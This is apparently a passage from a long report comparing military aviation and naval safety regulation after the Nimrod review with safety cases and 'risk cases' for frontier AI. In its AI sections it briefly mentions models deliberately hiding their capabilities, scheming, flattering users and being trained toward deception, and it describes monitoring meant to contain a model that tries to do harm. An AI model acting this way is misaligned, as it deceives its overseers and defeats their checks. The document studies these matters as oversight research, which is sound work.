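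The countries involved had a practical motive for common rules, because air forces that fly the same aircraft under different rules must each certify the same modification separately. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Flyer* (2016) gives the example of the Typhoon fighter, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together, and argues that common rules could considerably reduce the time and cost of certifying changes to it.

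Harmonisation also gives a country a reason to create a single military regulator, even if it has had no accident. Before one authority accepts another's certificates, it examines the other's competence and rules in a process called recognition. This is easier if one organisation is responsible for the whole subject. Hood expected the merger of Australia's three agencies to make recognition simpler, and the Australian Department of Defence (2022) says Defence set up DASA to match how international regulators are organised. So if a European country created a military aviation authority after 2009, the date alone would not show that the Nimrod review influenced the decision.

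The details of a reform sometimes help distinguish the two explanations. A defence force following Haddon-Cave would probably move its regulator away from the operators and change how people write safety cases. One joining the European system would adopt standard categories of approved organisation, license its technicians to a common standard and seek recognition from other authorities. Australia did all three. It printed the European rules in black and its own additions in green so that foreign readers could see where they differed. Hood and his colleagues summed up their approach as "as civil as possible, as military as necessary".

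Australia's 2016 rules make a "military air operator", typically the one-star commander of a group of aircraft, accountable for flying them safely. This role is similar to the duty holder that Britain introduced after Nimrod. DASA, however, describes the military air operator as an internationally recognised concept, and says it was needed because the old rules had confused responsibilities by placing a separate airworthiness authority in the chain of command. This explanation does not refer to the British reform, and the similarity does not by itself show British influence.

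Other countries may also have learned the Nimrod lessons through the European system. In 2014 the MAA prepared a presentation called "5 years on from Haddon-Cave", which the European Defence Agency published on its events pages. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MEAP17 Report* (2017) lists officials from the French and German military aviation authorities among the outsiders who assessed the British regulator that June. These officials could have learned from the British reforms, but the European project already had its own purpose and timetable.

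### Ships and submarines

The Australian Navy's reforms followed a similar pattern. In 2009 the Chief of Navy set up a Seaworthiness Board to give him independent reviews of ships and their equipment. According to Scoop's *Keynote address to the Australian Defence Magazine Congress*, delivered in February 2011, the board followed the air force's airworthiness system of the 1990s and exposed the poor condition of the amphibious ships in late 2010.

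Problems with those ships had built up over at least a decade, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Rizzo report released*. Ministers asked Paul Rizzo, an outside reviewer, for a plan, and he reported in 2011. His team included a retired air vice-marshal and a retired rear admiral. His 24 recommendations, summarised in the Australian Department of Defence's *Plan to Reform Support Ship Repair and Management Practices*, include rebuilding the Navy's engineering capability, managing risk through one integrated system and restoring the "cultural importance of technical integrity".

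These themes resemble those of the Nimrod review. The official summary does not mention that review, though the full report may have drawn on it. Rizzo could have identified the Navy's shortage of engineers without reference to the Nimrod accident, because the condition of the ships had already made it clear.

By 21 November 2014 the Navy had closed 22 of the 24 recommendations. The committee overseeing the work judged them by evidence of practical results, a more demanding standard than checking for a new written policy. To keep the reforms going, the Navy introduced a Seaworthiness Management System. It described the system as similar in conception to the airworthiness system (Royal Australian Navy, 2014), so the model it acknowledged was again Australian.

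A new Defence Seaworthiness Program is replacing that system. In a speech published by the Royal Australian Navy (2026) in September, the Chief of Navy said the program's designers had drawn on the development of Australia's airworthiness framework and on similar systems in partner nations. He did not name the nations, and although Britain may well be one of them, the speech does not document a link to Nimrod.

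Several of the ideas in the speech would have pleased Haddon-Cave. The commander who operates a group of vessels is responsible for their safety and has to show, with evidence, how they are operated safely. The system is meant to achieve outcomes rather than produce paperwork. Effort should match the danger, so a submarine's captain should spend a long time on the evidence for a hull valve whose failure could kill everyone on board, and much less on a valve that might spill fresh water on the deck.

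Some of this came from the Chief of Navy's own career. When he commanded the submarine force, a previous Chief of Navy insisted that he personally present the evidence that a submarine was safe to return to sea after a major refit. He spent weeks going through it line by line with his engineers because he knew he would be questioned on it. He differed from Haddon-Cave on one point, saying that the seaworthiness system must belong to command, not to the regulators. Haddon-Cave had wanted the regulator to own each aircraft's risk case.

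### How the regulators compare

None of the three regulators in this table is independent of its defence ministry, but they differ in how close they are to the people they regulate.

| Test | UK Military Aviation Authority | Australian Defence Aviation Safety Authority | Australian seaworthiness regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The ministry; a rear admiral led it in 2016 | Defence; an air commodore led it from 2016 to at least 2022 | Defence; in July 2024 its head was also head of naval engineering |
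| Who pays? | The ministry | Defence | Defence, through an office in Navy Headquarters |
| Can it stop operations? | It enforces the air safety rules | It enforces the rules and its own authorisations, but commanders may fly outside an aircraft's certificate in urgent cases | It can intervene, but command makes the final decision |
| Does it answer to an operator? | No; it answers through the Defence Safety Authority to the Secretary of State | Yes, to the Chief of Air Force | Yes, to the Chief of Navy |

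Official documents are least informative about the power to stop operations, because a regulator may be reluctant to use a power it has. The Australian seaworthiness regulator had the clearest conflict of interest. The rear admiral who signed the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Seaworthiness Regulatory System Publication 102* (2024) was both the regulator and the head of the Navy's engineers, so she was regulating a system that depended on her own branch. The new program improves on this by having separate bodies write the rules and check compliance, although the Chief of Navy still has authority over the whole system.

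### Whether a ministry can regulate itself

Critics can object that no regulator inside a defence ministry is really independent. Its head is usually an officer whose next posting depends on colleagues in the services, and its budget competes with spending on the equipment it regulates. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today* says the authority is outside the chain of command and its investigators are free from "financial, political and operational pressures". But its head answers to a minister, a politician responsible for the defence budget and military operations.

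An Australian dispute shows how this pressure can work. At a meeting in June 2017, senior aircrew harshly criticised Hood because his new regulations had dropped "operational airworthiness", an Australian term for the part of flight safety that depends on how people use an aircraft. They called for his removal, and somebody suggested shooting him. Air Vice-Marshal Gavin Turnbull, who outranked Hood, calmed the meeting and told him to come back with a solution that kept the term. Defence put the term into policy but left it out of the regulations.

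Many of the aircrew had lost friends in the accidents of the 1980s and 1990s, and they feared that Hood was undoing the rules that had stopped those accidents. They were not asking for lower standards. Turnbull also supported the reform. Even so, the regulator got through the meeting largely because a senior operator backed him, and he might not have that support in an argument about grounding a fleet before a deployment.

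The usual argument against an outside regulator is that it would lack access and military knowledge. Military aircraft carry secret equipment and fly in wars, where the safest course may be to accept a technical risk to avoid being shot down. When Australian Hercules transports developed structural cracks on operations in the Middle East, the technical regulator had to adapt its usual treatment of risk to account for threats to the aircraft, which a civil inspector would have found difficult. The Chief of Navy gave the example of the American regulator of nuclear-powered submarines, which sits beside the team running a trial and asks whether they have considered particular issues. This is possible only if the team trusts the regulator with everything it knows.

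DASA's experience supports the point about knowledge. In 2020 two retired senior officers, one of them Noel Schmidt, found that it lacked the competence or capacity to oversee flight operations. Defence responded in 2022 by giving DASA more posts for people with experience of operating aircraft. A regulator with no military staff would have been even less able to oversee those operations.

But this reply explains only why a regulator should employ military people and have access to military secrets, not why it should answer to the head of the service it regulates. Britain's regulator is staffed largely from the services but has reported to a minister since 2015.

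Australia's arrangement has some merit. A service chief who learns of a danger can act at once and cannot claim that safety was somebody else's job. Ministers are not always more cautious than service chiefs. In 2002 the Chief of Navy refused to provisionally accept the Super Seasprite, a naval helicopter, but the defence minister overruled him. Defence withdrew the helicopter's certificate in May 2006 because of concerns about its automatic flight controls, and the fleet was grounded. A new government cancelled the project in 2008. In Britain, the land systems regulator joined the Defence Safety Authority in 2015, but soldiers were still hurt in later trials of the Ajax vehicle.

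On balance, the British reporting line seems better, because a service chief needs aircraft or ships every day, while a minister is further from that need and has to answer to Parliament. The Seasprite case shows that the difference between the two is one of degree.

Both countries also use outsiders who understand the work but do not depend on the service for their next job. Some members of Australia's airworthiness boards are retired officers. The panel that audited the MAA in 2017 had nine members, from bodies that included Britain's civil aviation, workplace safety and healthcare regulators and the French and German authorities. It had a week to examine a sample of the MAA's work. The MAA's own director requested the audit, and a director who wanted to hide problems might not have done so.

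## Risk cases: a recommendation refused in defence and revived for AI

The MOD created the regulator Haddon-Cave wanted but refused to rename safety cases "risk cases". About fourteen years later, AI researchers cited him and took up the name, but proposed a different document.

### What Haddon-Cave meant by a risk case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep the concept of the safety case, provided that the documents were slimmed down and produced in-house (recommendation 22.1). Each aircraft type would have one concise risk case for its whole life, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks. He chose the name "risk case" to remind people that these documents are about "managing risk, not assuming safety" (22.2). The regulator and the armed services would write them rather than outsource the work to industry (22.3), and front-line maintainers and operators would have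 a major role (22.4). The MOD would also rewrite its rules to reflect the six SHAPED principles (22.5).

The principles address shortcomings on his list. "Succinct" and "document-lite" are aimed at overlong documents, "home-grown" at the use of outside consultants, "accessible" at documents that front-line staff cannot get hold of, "proportionate" at the equal treatment of trivial and catastrophic hazards, and "easy to understand" at obscure language.

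All six principles concern how people write and use the document. None requires looking for danger, so an author could still begin a short, clear, home-grown risk case by assuming that the aircraft is safe. Only the new name and the shorter definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", address that assumption.

The term "risk case" has since had three meanings. It can be a safety case with a new label and the same argument. It can be a replacement for the safety case, with a different top-level claim. Or it can be an opposing case, in which somebody else argues that the system is dangerous, and which a decision-maker reads alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave's proposal falls between the first two, because he kept the concept but changed what the author has to show. He did not propose an opposing case; each aircraft type was to have one document.

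### One hazard argued three ways

On XV230, fuel could collect in a compartment that contained a duct at about 400 degrees. This hazard, which destroyed the aircraft, shows how much depends on a case's top-level claim. The wording below is illustrative.

| | Safety case | Risk case in Haddon-Cave's sense | Opposing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The aircraft is acceptably safe from fire in this compartment | The risk of fire in this compartment is ALARP | Fuel can reach the hot duct in flight, and the crew could not put out the fire |
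| What the author looks for | Evidence of protection, such as insulation, fire suppression and a low leak rate | Every route by which fuel could reach the duct, the control on each route, and further measures worth their cost | One credible route that the controls do not block |
| The argument fails if | A supporting claim lacks evidence | A route has no working control, or somebody has overlooked a reasonable further measure | The controls block every route that the author can put forward |

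The first two columns are more alike than they look. The Health Foundation describes the core of a safety case as an argument that people have identified all the risks, controlled them and set up ways to monitor the controls. A good author would therefore list the routes in either a safety case or a risk case. A careless author can stop sooner with a safety case. If the design papers mention insulation, the safety-case author has some evidence and may move on, whereas the risk-case author still has to ask whether the insulation covers the whole duct.

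But that author could also rely on the design papers, because a claim about risk encourages people to look for hazards without forcing them to check the aircraft.

Someone writing an opposing case has more reason to check the official record, because they gain nothing by accepting it. For example, the safety case claimed that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, but the fleet had 30 coupling leaks in 1988. If that rate applied to each coupling and each aircraft had 100 couplings, 30 leaks would take 300,000 flying hours, or about 34 aircraft flying continuously for a year. No air force flies its aircraft continuously, so anyone with the fault records and an incentive to attack the figure could have shown that it was wrong.

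Someone whose job is to argue that a system is dangerous is also biased, and may list so many trivial hazards that readers again overlook the serious ones.

### Why the Ministry of Defence kept the old name

The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* sets the government's 2009 answers beside a progress report from 2011–12. The MOD rejected the name "risk case", saying that name changes would "add confusion" and that it could achieve the intent without them. In its answer to recommendation 22.1, it added that people across defence and the civil sector already used and understood the term "safety case".

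This is a sensible reason, since many contractors work for both sectors. But Haddon-Cave's complaint was that people in defence had come to misunderstand "safety case" as meaning a document that assumes safety. The MOD also used both names in the same set of answers, promising regulations on "platform risk cases" and agreeing that front-line staff should help to write "risk-cases".

The MOD accepted much of the substance of Haddon-Cave's recommendation. It adopted his principles for compiling safety cases, gave ownership of them to duty holders rather than the regulator, and continued to rely on manufacturers for the initial design safety case. It also accepted his new definition for aircraft, but kept the term "safety case". By the time of the progress report, operators and maintainers were increasingly involved, though the panel thought this was still developing. The panel did not examine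 in detail whether safety cases had become slimmer.

The new definition seems to have fared worst. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) expected the next issue of the relevant defence standard to include it. Yet the MAA's later manual defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system "is safe", and refers readers to that standard. The manual also requires the people accountable for a risk to use the safety case to show how they manage it, so Haddon-Cave's idea partly survived. Still, the old definition makes it harder to believe that the MOD achieved the recommendation's full intent without adopting the new name. The MOD did not try the new name, so nobody can say whether it would have worked better.

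"Safety case" remains the standard term across defence, as in the title of the MOD's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024). In its guidance for people who buy equipment, the MOD calls the safety case best practice partly because it has an assessment of risk at its core. If that were true of every safety case, the name "risk case" would be unnecessary, but it was not true of the Nimrod's in any useful sense.

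*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety researchers at the University of York, reports that authorities such as the MOD reviewed and rejected risk cases, but does not explain why. "Rejected" is too strong, because the MOD refused outright only to change the name. Kelly and McDermid's earlier advice, to argue that risks are controlled, was about substance. They also wanted the work to help managers decide which risks to accept and where to spend money on reducing them. Authors can do all of this in a document still called a safety case, which supports the MOD's answer.

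### The opposing case in AI

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024) brought the term "risk case" into AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They define a safety case as a rationale that a set of AI systems, deployed in a specific setting, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to argue that the probability of catastrophe over a stated period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

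They worried that a developer might leave out an important threat and that evaluators of the safety case might not notice. They took this concern from Leveson and cited a similar one in Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident. They recommended that regulators read a risk case, written by a competent group of outside experts, alongside each safety case, "essentially putting AI systems 'on trial'". Ideally the two sides would respond to each other several times and meet in person, as at the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts vote formally and much of the discussion is public. Regulators could fund the opposing experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

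Clymer and colleagues cite the Nimrod review but change its idea considerably. Haddon-Cave wanted insiders to write a single document, whereas they want outsiders to write a second one. They kept his name for it, "risk case", and his aim of making people look for danger, but gave up his "home-grown" principle.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research for policymakers, repeated the suggestion that regulators review safety cases alongside risk cases from "a red team of third-party experts". A red team looks for weaknesses by acting as an adversary. The entry on safety cases in the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), does not mention risk cases. That entry is only a few sentences long and gives no reason, so the omission does not show that the idea was rejected. Developers are not required to follow either edition, so the 2025 report also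 cited the suggestion without adopting it as a rule.

An opposing case is harder to write for an AI model than for an aircraft, where faults such as leaking fuel couplings leave entries in a maintenance log. A developer may argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe because it fails "proxy tasks" (safe substitutes for dangerous work), such as answering basic questions about developing biological weapons. The opponents would look for reasons why these failures might be misleading. Clymer and colleagues point out that new software built around a model can make it more capable after release, and that a more advanced system might deliberately hide what it can do.

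The opponents may therefore find nothing even though the model is dangerous. Finding nothing is stronger evidence of safety when the opponents are better at detecting flaws. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a catastrophic flaw. If a team that would detect such a flaw nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If the team would detect it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar warning about red teams, because software bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

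*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. The comparison with a criminal trial is misleading on this point, because a defendant goes free if the prosecution is weak, whereas a regulator who followed the paper would not approve a model merely because its opponents had a poor case.

### Whether the refusal counts against the opposing case

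Feakins and colleagues criticise the proposal because the MOD and others had rejected risk cases, Clymer and colleagues covered them in little detail, and risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

The MOD's refusal is weak evidence against an opposing case. The MOD feared that renaming a familiar document would confuse people, but here the new name is for an additional document. The MOD did not discuss a second document from an independent author in its answers. Its concern about confusion does apply to the term "risk case", which has gained another meaning since 2009.

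Feakins and colleagues are mostly right about the original purpose, although Haddon-Cave saw the change as keeping the concept in a better form. An idea can still be useful in ways its inventor did not intend. But Haddon-Cave's review is not evidence that opposing cases work, because he neither proposed nor tested one.

Feakins and colleagues point out that people justify safety cases for AI by their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if AI researchers abandon the established methods. Supporters of an opposing case therefore cannot rely on the record of the ordinary safety case. They have to argue for the opposing case on its merits or try it out.

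The complaint about detail is fair, because Clymer and colleagues give the proposal only a few paragraphs. They do not say how much access the opponents would have to the model, or what a regulator should do if both sides seem plausible.

Feakins and colleagues also have a broader objection to AI safety cases, which applies to opposing cases too. They think researchers concentrate too much on the decision to deploy a finished system, when a safety case should influence the system's design and continue throughout its life. An opposing case written just before release could stop the release, but by then changing the design would be expensive. Haddon-Cave's risk case was supposed to last for the life of the aircraft. Clymer and colleagues ask auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds after deployment, but they do not say whether the opponents would also continue their work.

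### Recorded doubts and separate challengers

Developers can also include objections in the safety case itself. In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, they must record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. If the claim is that insulation keeps fuel away from a hot duct, one defeater is that the insulation may have gaps. The developers can answer it by inspecting the duct and repairing any gaps. If they cannot readily answer a defeater, they record it as a residual doubt and estimate its importance at the end.

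*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI in stages. First, a team that includes cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and AI specialists holds regular sessions to attack its own argument. The organisation then appoints internal challengers who did not help to build the safety case. Finally, outsiders look for further defeaters, for example through rewards for finding faults. In support of this last stage, the paper cites an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. It leaves open whether answering a defeater should merely restore the original confidence in the argument. That seems to be the most a repair can justify, since mending a gap in an aircraft's insulation only brings the aircraft to the condition its designers had already assumed.

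Assurance 2.0 keeps each doubt next to the claim it threatens, so an engineer can act on it during design. But it also matters who can declare a doubt resolved. The Nimrod's fatal hazard was already on file as "Open" when the project team dismissed the doubt by calling the risk tolerable. A list of doubts can become paper safety if the developer decides when each one is resolved. The developer has no such power over objections in an opposing case written by somebody else.

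A separate challenger is a simpler arrangement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who develop protections against misuse, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. The red team may be internal or external. It also gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest.

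*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) comes close to combining the separate challenger with the opposing case. The safety case argues that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The paper recommends that each reviewer first read the safety case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team leader then assigns tasks by expertise, including checking the cited literature, looking for other ways harm could occur and developing "counter cases", a name that avoids the confusion with Haddon-Cave's proposal.

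Requiring reviewers to write a counter-case also makes negligent ones easier to spot. QinetiQ could approve the Nimrod Safety Case without reading the reports, but it could hardly have written a specific argument for how the aircraft might catch fire.

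## Paper safety and frontier AI safety cases

In 2024, few people had a clear idea of what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to describe one in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published that October. Safety engineers at the University of York have since objected that AI researchers borrowed the method but left out most of the work behind it, and that the result could be paper safety.

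### What an AI safety case claims

The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that a model cannot cause serious harm because it is not capable enough. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot available only through its servers. It might claim that for the next year the chatbot will not give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. It would have to argue that a novice would need help with certain laboratory tasks, that the chatbot fails tests of those tasks, that the tests brought out its full abilities, and that nobody will improve it enough within the year to change the result. The claim covers only the stated use, so the company would need a new argument if it later published the model for anyone to modify.

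Buhl and colleagues sketch a fuller example, without claiming that it would be good enough for a real model. Anyone with a free online account can use their imaginary system. The developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year. The argument allows for a year of expected improvements to the software and instructions around the model, and the developer must write a new safety case once improvements go beyond that. The evidence includes the test scripts, a report from outside red-teamers, and the findings of the experts who chose the capability limits.

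Nobody could confirm such a figure by watching the system run. If disasters happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), so it would take about 30 million years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million a year. Confidence in the figure therefore has to rest almost entirely on the safety case's argument. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, a reader can learn very little about the real risk from the one-in-ten-million figure. The Nimrod Safety Case contained a similar number, one coupling leak in a million flying hours, which was inconsistent with the fleet's fault records.

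Inability arguments also stop working once models improve enough to do something dangerous. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will contain the model, that it can be relied on not to use the ability to cause harm, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

### How the idea reached AI

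Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, who cite Haddon-Cave for the date. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people in other industries to doubt that fixed design rules made companies examine their systems thoroughly, and safety cases spread as the alternative.

AI researchers learned about safety cases partly from healthcare. When Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024, they cited a 2016 healthcare paper by Sujan and colleagues for the statement that six British industries use them. Buhl and colleagues cite the same paper and the Health Foundation's 2012 report. The 2016 paper uses Nimrod as a warning, so the AI literature has been indirectly linked to the review from the beginning.

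The idea spread quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, both use Clymer's and Buhl's papers to define "safety case". Feakins and colleagues compiled a list of the main work on AI safety cases and found that none of it had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field works to short deadlines.

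Buhl and colleagues give other reasons for safety cases besides the precedent in other industries. They think regulators would struggle to write detailed rules for systems that change so fast and that nobody fully understands. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and there are only a handful of developers, most of whom can afford to produce safety cases. The disadvantages are that outsiders find it harder to scrutinise a safety case than a published rule, and that regulators may come to depend on the industry for expertise. Buhl and colleagues would let regulators write fixed rules for the risks people understand best. As the most advanced models improve, regulators could also identify good practice in existing safety cases and turn it into rules for future systems of similar capability. These proposals partly address the objections of critics such as Steinzor, who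 prefer rules.

### What the AI papers take from Nimrod

Buhl and colleagues cite the Nimrod review when discussing who should check a safety case. It is one of four sources they give for the lesson that errors and confirmation bias may badly affect safety cases unless the reviewers are capable. The review supports this lesson, since QinetiQ approved work it had not read. But most of Haddon-Cave's complaints were about how people write and use safety cases, and better reviewers would fix only some of those problems.

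Buhl and colleagues report the general criticism, made by Leveson and others, that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues also accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They warn that using safety cases may be inadvisable if developers and regulators do not solve the problems of method and review, and they tell decision-makers not to rely on early ones.

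Feakins and colleagues cite the review more often, but mostly for background, such as the ALARP test. They also cite it for the meaning of paper safety, which they describe as a confirmatory, bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps safety arguments. This description covers false reassurance but puts less emphasis on the effort diverted from finding hazards. They do not compare AI practice with each of the shortcomings the review lists.

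Both papers base their definition of a safety case on the MOD's 2007 defence standard. Buhl and colleagues soften it to "safe enough". Feakins and colleagues quote it in full, including the requirement that the case be "compelling", and use that word in their title. Haddon-Cave had wanted the MOD to replace this definition because it encouraged people to assume safety.

### The charge of paper safety

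Feakins and colleagues describe safety engineering as a process that starts with hazards. Engineers list the ways a system could do harm, remove those they can, and make the others less likely or less severe. Whoever owns the remaining risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The safety case grows alongside this work, from the first design until the system is retired, and explains why the decisions were good enough.

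Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases usually start much later. A developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing serious. They compare this with aerospace, where manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller. But an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing.

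Their example of the alternative concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these weapons from its training text, and the developer cannot remove every passage that discusses them. The developer can use human ratings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some users will still get round the refusals. The developer can therefore train it further to reason about safety rules before it answers. At each step the developer records what it tried and what risk remains. The record also covers side effects. For example, training on human ratings can make a model flatter its users more, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

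OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that support the critique. During limited internal use, a model trained to work on tasks for a long time failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, so a safety case based only on those tests would have been wrong. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

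The critique fits some papers better than others. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focus on the decision to deploy. Buhl and colleagues call a safety case a living document. They want developers to sketch it while planning a training run, use the sketch to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and keep checking the case's claims after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it brief.

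Feakins and colleagues disagree more sharply with *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute. They read it as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable models. They think such arguments may matter more as models become more capable, because people understand those models so poorly. The Nimrod review supports their view, since it traced the accident largely to failures of organisation and culture.

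They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as initial training. The Nimrod's history supports this objection too, because the danger came from a combination of changes made years apart. An AI company could make the same mistake if one team approved a model for use without tools and another later connected it to the internet. But separate cases give managers several chances to stop, and a single case for a model's whole life could become very long. A sensible compromise would be to review each stage separately but make somebody responsible for how the stages interact.

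The York approach has weaknesses of its own. Feakins and colleagues illustrate it with a GSN diagram whose top claim is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", the kind of claim that Haddon-Cave thought could become self-fulfilling. They also acknowledge that extinction is hard to fit into a risk assessment because its severity seems infinite, and suggest that the ALARP test eases this problem. But the test seems to work only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in risk has an infinite benefit, and no cost can be grossly disproportionate to it.

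### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at York have also published an alternative, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and shows where they conflict. An integrated case connects the technical argument about a model to the people and organisations that use it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by making the effort proportionate to the risk in a particular setting. The method is meant for narrow AI tools as well as frontier models.

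This answers the main complaint about AI safety cases by treating the model as one part of a larger system. A hospital that used a chatbot to summarise patients' notes would have to consider both how often the chatbot makes mistakes and whether tired doctors check the summaries. Sujan, who led the healthcare study, and McDermid, who had advised starting from the operational end, are among the authors, so much of the approach comes from people who were working on safety cases before or alongside the Nimrod review.

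Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave trivial and catastrophic hazards the same attention. The method's breadth could easily lead to the same problem, because an author has to cover privacy, fairness and mass casualties in one argument. Proportionality is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on somebody judging correctly at the start which risks are serious.

### Why AI researchers began with sketches

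Researchers at the AI Security Institute wrote sketches of safety cases for advanced models, partly to find out in advance which claims nobody could yet support. The institute did not claim that it could already write complete ones. In one sketch, they argue that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to do harm. Another relies on training AI systems through debate, in which the systems challenge each other's answers. Buhl and colleagues similarly argued for starting early, because people will probably have to write safety cases to make progress on the method.

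A safety case sketch with an obvious gap is useful because researchers can work on the gap. The danger is that somebody later treats the sketch as finished. BAE Systems' reports on the Nimrod listed many hazards as open, but people still took the work to be complete.

Hilton and colleagues set out open problems, including which notation suits AI, what the top-level claim should be, and which hazards a safety case should cover. They also ask how far current training methods encourage models to deceive, and Feakins and colleagues agree that a safety case should address this sort of question.

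Their uncertainty about hazards is also a reply to the York critique. An aircraft engineer can start from industry standards and decades of accident reports, but nobody has a mature list of hazards for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues partly concede this. They ask, for example, whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who should decide. They also list the lack of agreed standards among the biggest obstacles to their approach.

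The reply explains why developers cannot complete a hazard analysis now, but it does not justify putting off a partial one. A mature hazard list would not be enough either, because the hazard that destroyed XV230 was on the Nimrod's list and the project team misjudged it.

### Greenblatt's doubts

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says he would prefer companies to collect and publish evidence about the risks rather than write safety cases. He doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases in time. He also thinks that employees who have to argue that their company's plans are safe may stop looking at the evidence impartially.

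This is very close to Haddon-Cave's complaint about self-fulfilling prophecies. A risk report resembles his risk case because its author does not start from the claim that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases, as engineers understand them, are supposed to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version of the method. That does not fully answer Greenblatt, because he is predicting what companies will write when they are competing to release models, and a better definition of a safety case would not change their incentives.

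Risk reports have a different weakness, because an author can describe serious dangers without having to conclude anything. Hospital managers who received candid safety cases did not always know what to do with them. If a company has to support a claim of safety before it may proceed, and cannot, it should at least be clear that it may not proceed.

### The Nimrod shortcomings applied to AI

Only some of the parallels in this table come from other writers. The rest are the present author's.

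| Nimrod shortcoming | Matching feature of AI practice | Who draws the parallel | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors wrote the safety case long after others had fixed the design | Developers argue for safety when a model is ready for release | Feakins and colleagues, for safety cases in general | A developer can still retrain or withhold a new model, whereas the Nimrod fleet had flown for decades |
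| The authors assumed that the aircraft was safe | Writing the case may bias a company's judgement | Greenblatt makes the point about AI; the comparison is the author's | Evaluators look directly for dangerous abilities, although the company benefits if they find none |
| Operators and maintainers took no part | Customers, who know how they use a model, usually have no part in writing the case | The author | The developer's staff write the case themselves and often use the model |
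| The safety case described a better aircraft than the real one | Tests before deployment can miss failures that appear in use | The author, from the failures that OpenAI reported | The Nimrod had fault records that nobody used; a new model has no operating record |
| The safety case sat unused | Developers give less attention to hazards after release | Feakins and colleagues, citing Kelly | A company may replace a model before anyone needs to revise its safety case |
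| QinetiQ approved work it had not read | Reviewers may lack the time or expertise to find errors | Buhl and colleagues, in general terms | QinetiQ's staff could have understood the reports, but nobody fully understands a frontier model |

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house because the people who run a system know it best. AI companies already write their own, but this is a weaker safeguard for them than it would be for an air force. Even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it produces its answers. Aircrew also had a personal interest in the Nimrod's safety because they flew in it, whereas an AI company's staff are not exposed to its product in that way and may gain financially from its release.

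AI models are replaced much sooner than aircraft. Work on the Nimrod Safety Case took four years, whereas OpenAI had planned to release a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model about a month after the original. Nobody writing a safety case for such a model has to search thirty-year-old design papers, but minor faults also have very little time to reveal a major one. The Nimrod's coupling leaks, which were a warning of this kind, built up over many years. An AI developer can collect far more data in a month than an air force could, because so many people use a model at once, but the next model may behave differently.

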